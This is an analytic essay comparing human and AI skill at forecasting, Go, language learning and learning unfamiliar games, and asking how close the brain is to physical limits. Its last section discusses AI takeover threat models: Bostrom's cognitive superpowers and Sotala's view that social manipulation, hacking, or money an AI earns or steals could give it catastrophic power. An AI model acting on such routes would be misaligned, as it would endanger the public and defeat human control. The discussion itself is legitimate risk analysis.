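Forecasts are easier to score than most of the judgements in which psychologists have found biases, because a forecaster says how likely an event is and we can later check whether it happened. Some things cannot be known in advance, so forecasting accuracy has a ceiling. The disagreement is about how far below it people are.

### Patterns and simulations

Sotala made forecasting central to his 2017 argument that AI could substantially exceed human intelligence. In the revised version of his paper, he treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from little information, which actions will best achieve a goal. He divides expertise into a large stock of learned patterns and the ability to use them in mental simulations.

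Much of his evidence comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and other experts make decisions. In one case, a lieutenant and his crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was also too hot and too quiet for a small fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor then collapsed into a basement fire he hadn't known about. He had noticed that the situation didn't fit the pattern of a kitchen fire, but he couldn't say so at the time and attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

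Experts turn to simulation when they don't recognise a situation. A firefighter planning a difficult rescue might imagine attaching a harness at different points on the person's body to check whether each would hurt them. Klein found that such simulations usually contain only about three causal factors and six steps, and suspected that working memory sets the limit. One professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict, fairly accurately, how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. People with less expertise named only two factors and did not simulate anything.

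The professor's main mistake was to expect unemployment to rise faster than it did. It rose more slowly because the government was slow to close unproductive factories. Sotala points out that an explicit model makes such errors easy to correct, since the government's caution can be added as a fourth factor. A machine with more working memory could include many more factors, and computer models with thousands of variables already exist. Such a machine could also investigate several parts of a question at once and share the findings between them, whereas a person who stops to research one part may lose track of the whole.

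However, more factors help only if the simulation correctly represents how they affect one another, and the number of pairs to model rises from three with three factors to 435 with 30. With few past cases, a large simulation may predict worse than a small one, just as elaborate formulas can be less accurate than crude rules. Sotala also concedes that working memory is not like a computer's memory chips. It may depend on how well a mind separates relevant information from irrelevant, which adding hardware alone would not improve.

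### Noise and complexity

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argues that the world's unpredictability limits how intelligent anything can be. The number of possibilities grows exponentially as a forecaster looks further ahead, and small errors in the starting information accumulate. Beyond some point, the errors are so large that more computing power doesn't improve the prediction.

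Weather shows how severe this can be. If an error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a hundredfold, the forecast is useful for about 13 days. With measurements ten times as precise, the error could grow a thousandfold first, but this would add only about seven days. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the actual limit for weather forecasts at about 15 days.

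Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that their existence doesn't show that people are near them. The limits also depend partly on the forecaster's tools, since weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Even events that nobody foresees can have foreseeable consequences. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, forecasters could reasonably estimate how likely the Taliban were to hand over Osama bin Laden. A machine that could forecast no further ahead than people might still be much more accurate about the next few months.

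### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance has an error of 0.2 if it happens, which gives a score of 0.04, and an error of 0.8 if it doesn't, which gives 0.64. Lower scores are better. Here are three forecasters who each predict three events, of which the first and third happen:

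| Forecaster | First event | Second event | Third event | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 60% | 0.07 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0.21 |

The overconfident forecaster got two events exactly right, but one bad miss left them with a score only slightly better than that of someone who knew nothing.

Even a perfect forecaster would rarely score 0. If the available information makes an event p likely and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

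p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecast's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of the uncertainty that the available information leaves and the forecaster's own error. If an event is 70 per cent likely, the best possible forecast has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 90 per cent has an expected score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50 per cent. A bad score can therefore come from hard questions as well as from bad forecasting. Research can reduce the forecaster's error, and it can also reduce the remaining uncertainty, because new information may move the probability closer to 0 or 1.

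### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence on how well people can forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead. From 2011, volunteers competed in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch before a certain date, or Robert Mugabe losing the presidency of Zimbabwe. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to test whether training and teamwork improved accuracy. They called the most accurate participants superforecasters.

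Sotala reports the results on an older version of the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of his. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.125 and the other participants 0.185. Answering 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25. A well-calibrated person who was 76 per cent sure of every answer would expect to score about 0.185, and one who was 85 per cent sure would expect about 0.125.

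Because the researchers chose superforecasters for their good scores, luck probably exaggerated this first gap. The superforecasters' score improved to 0.035 by the end of the second year, which suggests most of their skill was real. But an improvement that large may also mean the second year's questions were easier.

According to Sotala, superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than other forecasters were about events 100 days away. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues that gives a larger difference, of 300 days against 60. That figure measures how well people distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't, which is only one part of accuracy, so both comparisons may be right. The best forecasters reportedly did better than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

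The superforecasters' methods were mostly simple. One question asked whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Bill Flack, a superforecaster, first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years. He then listed how it could have got there. Israel might have poisoned Arafat, his Palestinian enemies might have done so, or someone might have contaminated the body later to incriminate Israel. If these had independent chances of 20, 10 and 10 per cent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 35 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent that someone who considered only Israel would have given.

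Superforecasters also distinguished between chances of, say, 3 and 4 per cent. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 5 per cent made them less accurate, so the fine distinctions contained information.

### What small improvements imply

Training and teamwork both helped ordinary forecasters. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that reading a tutorial for about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent over a year. According to Sotala's figures, teams scored between 0.025 and 0.05 better than individuals with similar training in the first year, and between 0.01 and 0.04 better in the second. The difference between superforecasters and everyone else in the first year was 0.06, so in some comparisons teamwork alone had nearly as large an effect.

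If ordinary forecasters had already been near the limit set by the available information, no change of method could have helped them much. Training helped even though it took very little time and added no brain tissue, so people's usual way of forecasting is not the best a human brain can do. Teamwork is weaker evidence of this, since a team pools several people's knowledge and effort.

The superforecasters' lead also weakens Lawrence's argument as it applies to people. If each step further into the future always took exponentially more computation, forecasting three times as far ahead would have taken enormous effort. Some superforecasters divided only a few hours a day among many questions, so Sotala thinks they can't have considered vastly more factors than other people did. In politics, at least over a few months, most people's methods seem to leave their forecasts well short of what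 is possible.

### When experience produces skill

In a 2009 paper, Klein and Daniel Kahneman tried to settle when to trust an expert's intuition. Klein had mostly studied experts who did well, while Kahneman had helped found research on biases. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough that certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

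Firefighting and medicine are fairly regular by this standard. So is poker, because good play wins more often over time even though luck decides many hands. Kahneman and Klein thought individual share prices and long-term political events had almost no regularity that anyone could learn. As this would predict, a later meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues found that practice makes more difference in more predictable activities.

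Weather forecasters face the same kind of problem every day and soon find out whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never learn the answer. If the analyst does badly, the cause could be a poor cognitive algorithm, but it could also be too little feedback to learn from or events that are unpredictable.

In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attributed this to the unpredictability of the events rather than to the experts. As an example, they gave about a one in eight chance that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao would all have been female. The twentieth century would then have been very different, but nobody could have said how.

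When experts do no better than novices, the task may be impossible, or both groups may be using poor methods. The Good Judgment Project showed that poor methods were part of the explanation for political questions over periods of up to about a year. It didn't show the same for periods of decades, and Kahneman and Klein may well be right that forecasting that far ahead is impossible.

An AI can practise forecasting the same event repeatedly with feedback, which a person can't do after learning the outcome. Hindustan Times describes how developers give their AI a snapshot of old information, ask it about an event that has since happened, score the answer, change its instructions and try again. This works only if the AI doesn't already know what happened, a condition that also matters a great deal when people test it.

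### How AI forecasters work, and how to test them fairly

Today's AI forecasters are mostly large language models running inside a program that guides them through research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one made by the company FutureSearch. The question was whether the rate of respiratory infections in America would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three helper programs to research parts of the question and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a 7 per cent chance, because halving the rate would require several unlikely things to happen together. This procedure is close to the one Sotala proposed in 2017.

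AI's main advantage in forecasting may be research rather than larger simulations. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, says that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He now thinks that human forecasters often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long.

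The easiest way to test such a system is to ask it about past events, but a language model may have read about the outcome during training or may find it in a misdated search result. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives this as a reason to doubt several claims of superhuman accuracy. It cites a study in which telling models to pretend not to know an answer left a 52 per cent gap in Brier score. More reliable tests use events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't have leaked into training data or search results.

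### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses only questions about the future. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates others from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The trend at the time pointed to AI matching them around November 2026.

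In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute cautioned that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

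The comparison has a serious weakness. The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in the test worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is reasonable. In AI's favor, a reader commenting beneath Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* points out that the human score comes from the median of many superforecasters, which is usually better than one person's forecast.

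An AI might also do well on market questions by copying the market's current price, which forecasters can see and which already combines many people's judgements. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices. None clearly beat the prices after correcting for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Parity between AI and superforecasters on these questions may partly mean that neither adds much to the market price.

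### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares AI with people who are forecasting at the same time. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros and selects for their excellent records, answered 99 of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* combined their forecasts and compared them with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their scores on other questions. The bots could not see the Pros' answers. For each question with a yes-or-no answer, the bots' score was

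100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

using the probability that each side gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the Pros did better. The last column of this table converts each average into the probability that the bots would have given to the right answer if the Pros had given it 80 per cent:

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
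| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The 95 per cent interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' lead could have been luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, which gives no reason to think either team was better.

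Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, and in summer Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Bots gain more than Pros from combining their forecasts, but only when the bots are good. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, far below the ten best.

### The Metaculus Cup

An AI did win another competition, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which ended in September. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times. In the spring Cup, the best AI had come third. The questions were about events over roughly the next four months, such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak.

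The margin seems to have been modest. On 20 August, about two weeks before the end, the leading bot had 660.6 points and the best human 620.6, according to Telling the Future. A Cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten notes, so luck strongly affects who wins. Three AIs in the top five is better evidence than one win, but the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and some probably used AI for their research.

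Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 building the winning bot, which beat four companies that had together raised more than $15 million. If one person can do this with models that anyone can buy, accurate short-term forecasts are likely to become cheap.

### How close is the ceiling?

Nobody has measured the ceiling for forecasts of world events. Doing so would require knowing the true probability, p, in the formula for the Brier score, and most political questions arise only once. Researchers can build an ideal observer for faces in visual noise because they created the noise, but they can't rerun an election to see how often each candidate would win.

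Ordinary forecasters had a lot of room to improve, since training, teamwork and better methods all improved their results. An experiment cited in *AI forecasting in 2026* found that people were also 24 to 28 per cent more accurate with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now a very old model.

It is harder to say whether the best human forecasters are close to the limit. AI has caught up with them on short-term questions, possibly because both are approaching the same limit. The bots gained almost 19 points on the Pros between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by summer. But two seasons are too few to show a plateau, and the one-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. If much better models stayed level with the Pros for several years, a shared limit would become the most likely explanation.

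Telling the Future reports that AI forecasters still can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident. If systems that make avoidable mistakes can equal the best humans, then the best humans probably don't forecast as well as possible either. Prediction markets provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the market Kalshi in seven months, which suggests that prices didn't already reflect everything knowable. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the luckiest of many traders would also have a remarkable record.

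Success at one kind of question may not carry over to others. Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they chose a particular policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when researchers tested it about a year earlier, and that experts think it is still behind top superforecasters. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge on events years away, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this. People and machines also get very little feedback on long-range forecasts, so the upper limit on accuracy is hardest to determine for them.

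## Go, language and learning from limited experience

A learner's skill is separate from its sample efficiency, which is how little experience it needs to reach a given level of skill. A person could play a game far below the best possible standard and still have learned it from far fewer games than a machine that beats them. The board game Go is a good test of both skill and sample efficiency because every game ends with a clear result, whereas a forecaster may wait months for one. Evolution also did not select for skill at Go, since the game is only a few thousand years old and has little to do with survival.

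### How AlphaGo Zero overtook the best players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started from random play.

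AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and gives each move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The search usually finds better moves than the network proposes by itself, so training adjusts the network to propose those moves next time. A better network then makes the search better, and the cycle repeats. Apart from a small term that discourages overfitting, training minimises

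(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the result the network predicted, p is the network's probability for each move, and π is the search's probability for it. The first part grows as the predicted result gets further from the actual one, and the rest grows when the network gives low probability to moves that have high probability in the search.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and won them all. It used 4 of Google's specialised chips and its opponent used 48, so extra hardware can't explain the result. A larger version trained for 40 days. It then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, which is also common in chess:

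| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

On this scale, a player who is d points ahead should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, which implies it would lose to AlphaGo Lee about once in 4,000 games. The best human players were therefore far from optimal play, even though people had studied the game for thousands of years.

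Part of the machine's lead comes from speed. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, so the rest of its strength came from examining far more positions than a person could in the same time. But professionals could also have played better without thinking faster, since their play improved after 2016.

### What professionals learned from machines

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of human moves improved little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

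Human Go players had not reached their ceiling by 2015, though this record would have looked like good evidence that they had. Full-time professionals with strong incentives had barely improved in two generations, but people with the same kind of brain soon played better, so the plateau must have had another cause. Perhaps players lacked feedback on individual moves. Someone who loses after 200 moves can't easily tell which of them was the mistake, whereas a program can score every one.

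Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 per cent of games differ from every previously recorded game by move 21. Players also began to try new moves earlier in the game. New moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index before AI, but only 0.09 points lower afterwards.

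Some of the improvement may only be that players' moves became more like KataGo's, since KataGo was used to evaluate them. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes another study, of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that players made better decisions when they used AI-suggested strategies.

Superhuman play isn't optimal either. AlphaGo Lee, which beat a champion, lost every game to AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program purely to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97 per cent of their games. Human amateurs could beat this program, but it steered KataGo into positions where KataGo failed to defend a large ring of its own stones. Human experts learned this tactic and used it to beat strong programs.

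### How many games it takes

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training, and a larger version played 29 million in 40 days. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that a professional in training plays 4,000 games a year for ten years, or 40,000 in all.

The fairest comparison counts only the games the program needed to reach champion level. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of its 72-hour run. If it played at a steady rate, it had played about 2.5 million games by then, about 60 times as many as the professional plays.

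Cannell seems to have made an arithmetic error in estimating that a later program, AlphaZero, matched human champions after only 40,000 games. He counts 100,000 training updates of 4,000 positions each as 4 million positions, but the product is 400 million. At his assumed 100 positions per game, that is equivalent to 4 million games.

The professional also had a great deal of help beyond the 40,000 games. Students learn from teachers, books and records of other people's games, which contain lessons from millions of games played over many centuries. AlphaGo Zero had to discover everything for itself. It found many of the standard corner sequences and later preferred new ones. But it learned only late in training how to handle ladders, long chains of threatened captures that human players study at the beginning.

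The program also had far more practice within each game. If a game lasts 200 moves, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move come to about 1.6 trillion simulations. A person who played 40,000 games and imagined 100 positions before each of their own 100 moves per game would imagine 400 million positions. People therefore seem to learn much more from each position they consider, as Cannell also concludes.

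Machines can make up for limited experience by computing more. Cannell gives the example of EfficientZero, which learned to play Atari games at a human level from only two hours of play by evaluating a huge number of imagined positions.

### How many words it takes

Children learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. At the highest rate, a child has heard about 100 million words by age 14. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), developers typically train current large language models on trillions of words. A model trained on ten trillion words gets about 100,000 times as many words as that 14-year-old has heard.

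The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. One test checks whether the model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "the cats sleep", than to an incorrect one, such as "the cats sleeps". *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first winners did better on the challenge's tests than Llama 2, which had trained on vastly more text. A hundred million words are evidently enough for a machine to learn much of English grammar. But the tests don't measure how much a model knows about the world, which is one of the main things larger models learn from their trillions of extra words.

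The models' training also differs from a child's experience. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the text in the first challenge was of a kind that a child might plausibly meet, and the rest included Wikipedia. The rules described in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) let a model go through its text ten times, so it can process a billion words in total. They also set no limit on computing power. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) found that entries that used more computing power did considerably better, so here too computation can partly replace experience.

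The best models may not learn as children do. The 2025 winner on the language tests in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides of each gap, whereas a child hears a sentence in order. The organisers now rank entries separately by how closely they resemble human learners. The main tracks have so far used only English, so it is unclear whether the methods work as well in other languages. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track that adds Dutch and Chinese.

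### What evolution and the senses supply

Counting words may exaggerate how efficiently children learn. A neural network starts with random settings, while a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If we count evolution as training, humans have had an enormous amount of it.

However, evolution can't have supplied the missing words directly, because the genome is too small. It holds less than a gigabyte (8 billion bits) for the whole body. At Cannell's figure of about ten bits per word, that is less information than 800 million words contain. But even a few innate assumptions could greatly reduce the experience a child needs. A child who assumes that the world contains objects, and that people usually talk about what they are looking at, can immediately rule out most possible meanings of a new word.

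Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 100,000 bits with each glance and makes about 10 billion glances in a lifetime. This comes to 10¹⁵ bits, about as much information as 100 trillion words of text. By that count, people learn from more data than language models do.

Raw bits are a poor measure, though, because most of what a child sees has nothing to do with grammar. Children born blind also learn to speak well. Pictures haven't yet helped machines much in this setting either. In the second BabyLM Challenge, no entry in the text-and-image track beat the organisers' baseline models. That could mean that pictures add little, or that current models use them poorly.

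Machines come closer to human sample efficiency when the task itself is visual. Cannell describes a system from about 2021 that matched a trained person at naming what was in photographs, using about 100 labelled examples per category. A person could look through all the examples in about 40 hours, though the system went through them several times. The person would also have seen perhaps a billion unlabelled images by the age of 32.

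People's advantage in learning language probably comes from a mixture of inherited structure, richer experience and a better way of learning, but we don't know how much each contributes. The advantage is only over present machines, so it doesn't show that children learn language near-optimally. To know that, we would need to know the smallest number of words from which an ideal learner could learn a language, and nobody has measured it.

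### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than as skill at any particular task. On this definition, a program that needs millions of games to master Go may be less intelligent than a person it always beats. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test, which Chollet helped design, that applies this idea to unfamiliar games.

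A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity.

The Foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished on first sight. Its headline result, that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, therefore means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person could solve them all.

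An AI's score depends on how many moves it needs. For each level that it finishes, it receives

(human moves / AI moves)²

where the human figure comes from roughly the middle performer among the people who finished that level. An AI that needs twice as many moves scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more.

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 had 0.2 per cent. The Foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many moves as the human baseline. A model that finished a level just within that limit would have earned 4 per cent, so the models must have failed almost everything beyond the easiest levels.

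Scores then rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.2 per cent for that model in July. The Foundation's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave Astra 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, which the Foundation uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms. If Astra had finished every level equally efficiently, this score would mean that it needed about 26 per cent more moves than the human baseline. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a set-up that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The gap suggests that Astra's remaining errors on the standard set-up had more to do with keeping track of a long game than with working out its rules.

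ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves within the game. It doesn't limit how long a model can reason between moves, or count the trillions of words in its earlier training. So Astra's score shows that a system can learn a new game from little experience after vast general training, but not that the training itself was efficient.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Foundation believes something like this happened with two earlier versions of the test. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used those tests' code for matching numbers to colours without having been given it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible.

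The test can't show how far people are from the best possible performance either, because an AI gets no extra credit for being more than 15 per cent more efficient than the human baseline. Even an ideal player would need some moves to discover the rules, and the Foundation has no measure of how few would be enough.

### Research mathematics

AI has also improved quickly at advanced mathematics, which is too recent for evolution to have prepared people for it. When the research organisation Epoch AI added a top tier of research-level problems to FrontierMath in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent in September 2026, and then the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch had corrected the problems and removed several between the two results, so the percentages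 aren't strictly comparable, but corrections can't explain most of such a large rise. As in Go, high performance is weak evidence of sample efficiency, since these models had probably trained on more mathematics than any mathematician could read.

### Is the brain near the physical limits?

People learn with a brain that uses very little power, and Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that no ordinary computer could match it using much less. If so, a machine as capable as a brain would already have made most of the possible gains in energy efficiency, leaving less room for a sudden leap beyond human ability.

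He starts from Landauer's limit, the smallest amount of energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the limit is about 0.02 electronvolts. But Cannell says that a switch using so little energy would be wrong almost half the time, and that a reliable one needs about 1 electronvolt. He estimates that the brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt to send signals through its wiring, and about as much again to combine them at the connections between neurons. The brain uses about 10 watts by his estimate, so he concludes that it is within a factor of about ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

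*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. When a computer erases a bit, it can in principle recover most of the energy that represented it, even if the switch is very reliable. Moving information also requires no minimum amount of energy. For example, a hard disk drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy. Cannell's figure for multiplying two 8-bit numbers, about 6,000 electronvolts, assumes that the computer uses analogue signals as the brain does. A digital computer could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts, almost 19,000 times less.

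Cannell replied that such savings would need exotic technology, such as reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and may never be practical. He agreed that he should describe his limits as limits for conventional computing. Two scientists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also doubted that the brain is near the fundamental limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel says the brain is very unlikely to be near it, and points out that the nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than the message requires. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert makes a similar point about the complicated machinery a neuron needs to send a single bit.

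The brain may therefore be close to the limit for conventional hardware of its size and still be far from what physics allows. We can't infer much about the quality of human thinking from either claim, because a brain could use energy efficiently and still run a poor algorithm for playing Go. Cannell sets aside learned methods of thinking, such as those people use to develop theories or make investments, and accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

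### Why energy efficiency doesn't cap capability

Energy efficiency limits how much a machine can do with a given amount of power, but its owners can supply more. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 10 million brains at 10 watts each. If its computers were a thousand times less efficient than brains, it could still do the work of 10,000 brains.

Electricity needn't be the main cost of thinking, which makes energy use less important. Cannell estimates that engineers who knew how the brain works could run a mind of its size on about 1,000 watts, a hundred times what a brain uses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 10 cents an hour. The chips would cost more than that, but an employer comparing the machine with a person would care about the total cost rather than the energy use.

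But extra computing power doesn't automatically produce a better mind. Cannell estimates that holding a brain-sized network in memory would take about 1,000 graphics chips, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it at roughly the speed of a brain. Running that many copies of a good forecaster would let each one research a different question, but it wouldn't make a mediocre Go player able to beat a champion.

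## Which gaps could give AI a strategic advantage

Being much better than people at a skill doesn't necessarily give an AI or its owners power. The best Go programs are far better than any human player but give their owners no power over anyone, while a much smaller lead at breaking into computers could be dangerous.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a technological or other lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world completely. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala adds a weaker concept, the major strategic advantage, which is enough capability to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophe as serious harm around the world, with ten million deaths or more.

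Sotala argues that an AI could be this dangerous without being superintelligent. It would need only a few "crucial capabilities", such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, and could be mediocre at everything else. The level of skill it needs depends on the defences it faces. A person of ordinary intelligence who controls a country's nuclear arsenal could already start a world war. Near-optimal human skills therefore protect people only against an attacker who has to beat them at those skills.

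### Six superpowers and seven skills

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an advanced AI might develop. The seven human skills that the earlier sections examined match them only partly:

| Superpower | What it means | Related human skills |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems | Learning from limited experience |
| Strategising | Making long-term plans for distant goals | Forecasting, judgement under uncertainty |
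| Social manipulation | Getting people to do what one wants | Persuasion, reading people, tracking relationships |
| Hacking | Breaking into computer systems | None |
| Technology research | Inventing and developing technology | Learning from limited experience, in part |
| Economic productivity | Earning money through useful work | Forecasting, in part |

Of the six, only social manipulation depends mainly on abilities that evolution strongly selected for. Evolution did not select for finding flaws in software, for example. Even if it had perfected human social skill, AI could still surpass people at the other five.

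Face recognition matches none of the six. It can help a government that already has police and cameras find its opponents, but a system that could only recognise faces could not act on its identifications.

One superpower can also make up for the lack of another. An AI that earned or stole enough money could pay people to do research for it, and a persuasive one might talk researchers into helping.

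### Comparing the gaps

This table summarises the seven cases. Several entries are rough judgements, because nobody has measured how strongly evolution selected most of these skills.

| Skill | Selection during evolution | Human distance from the best possible | AI against the best humans in 2026 | Can its owner copy AI's edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
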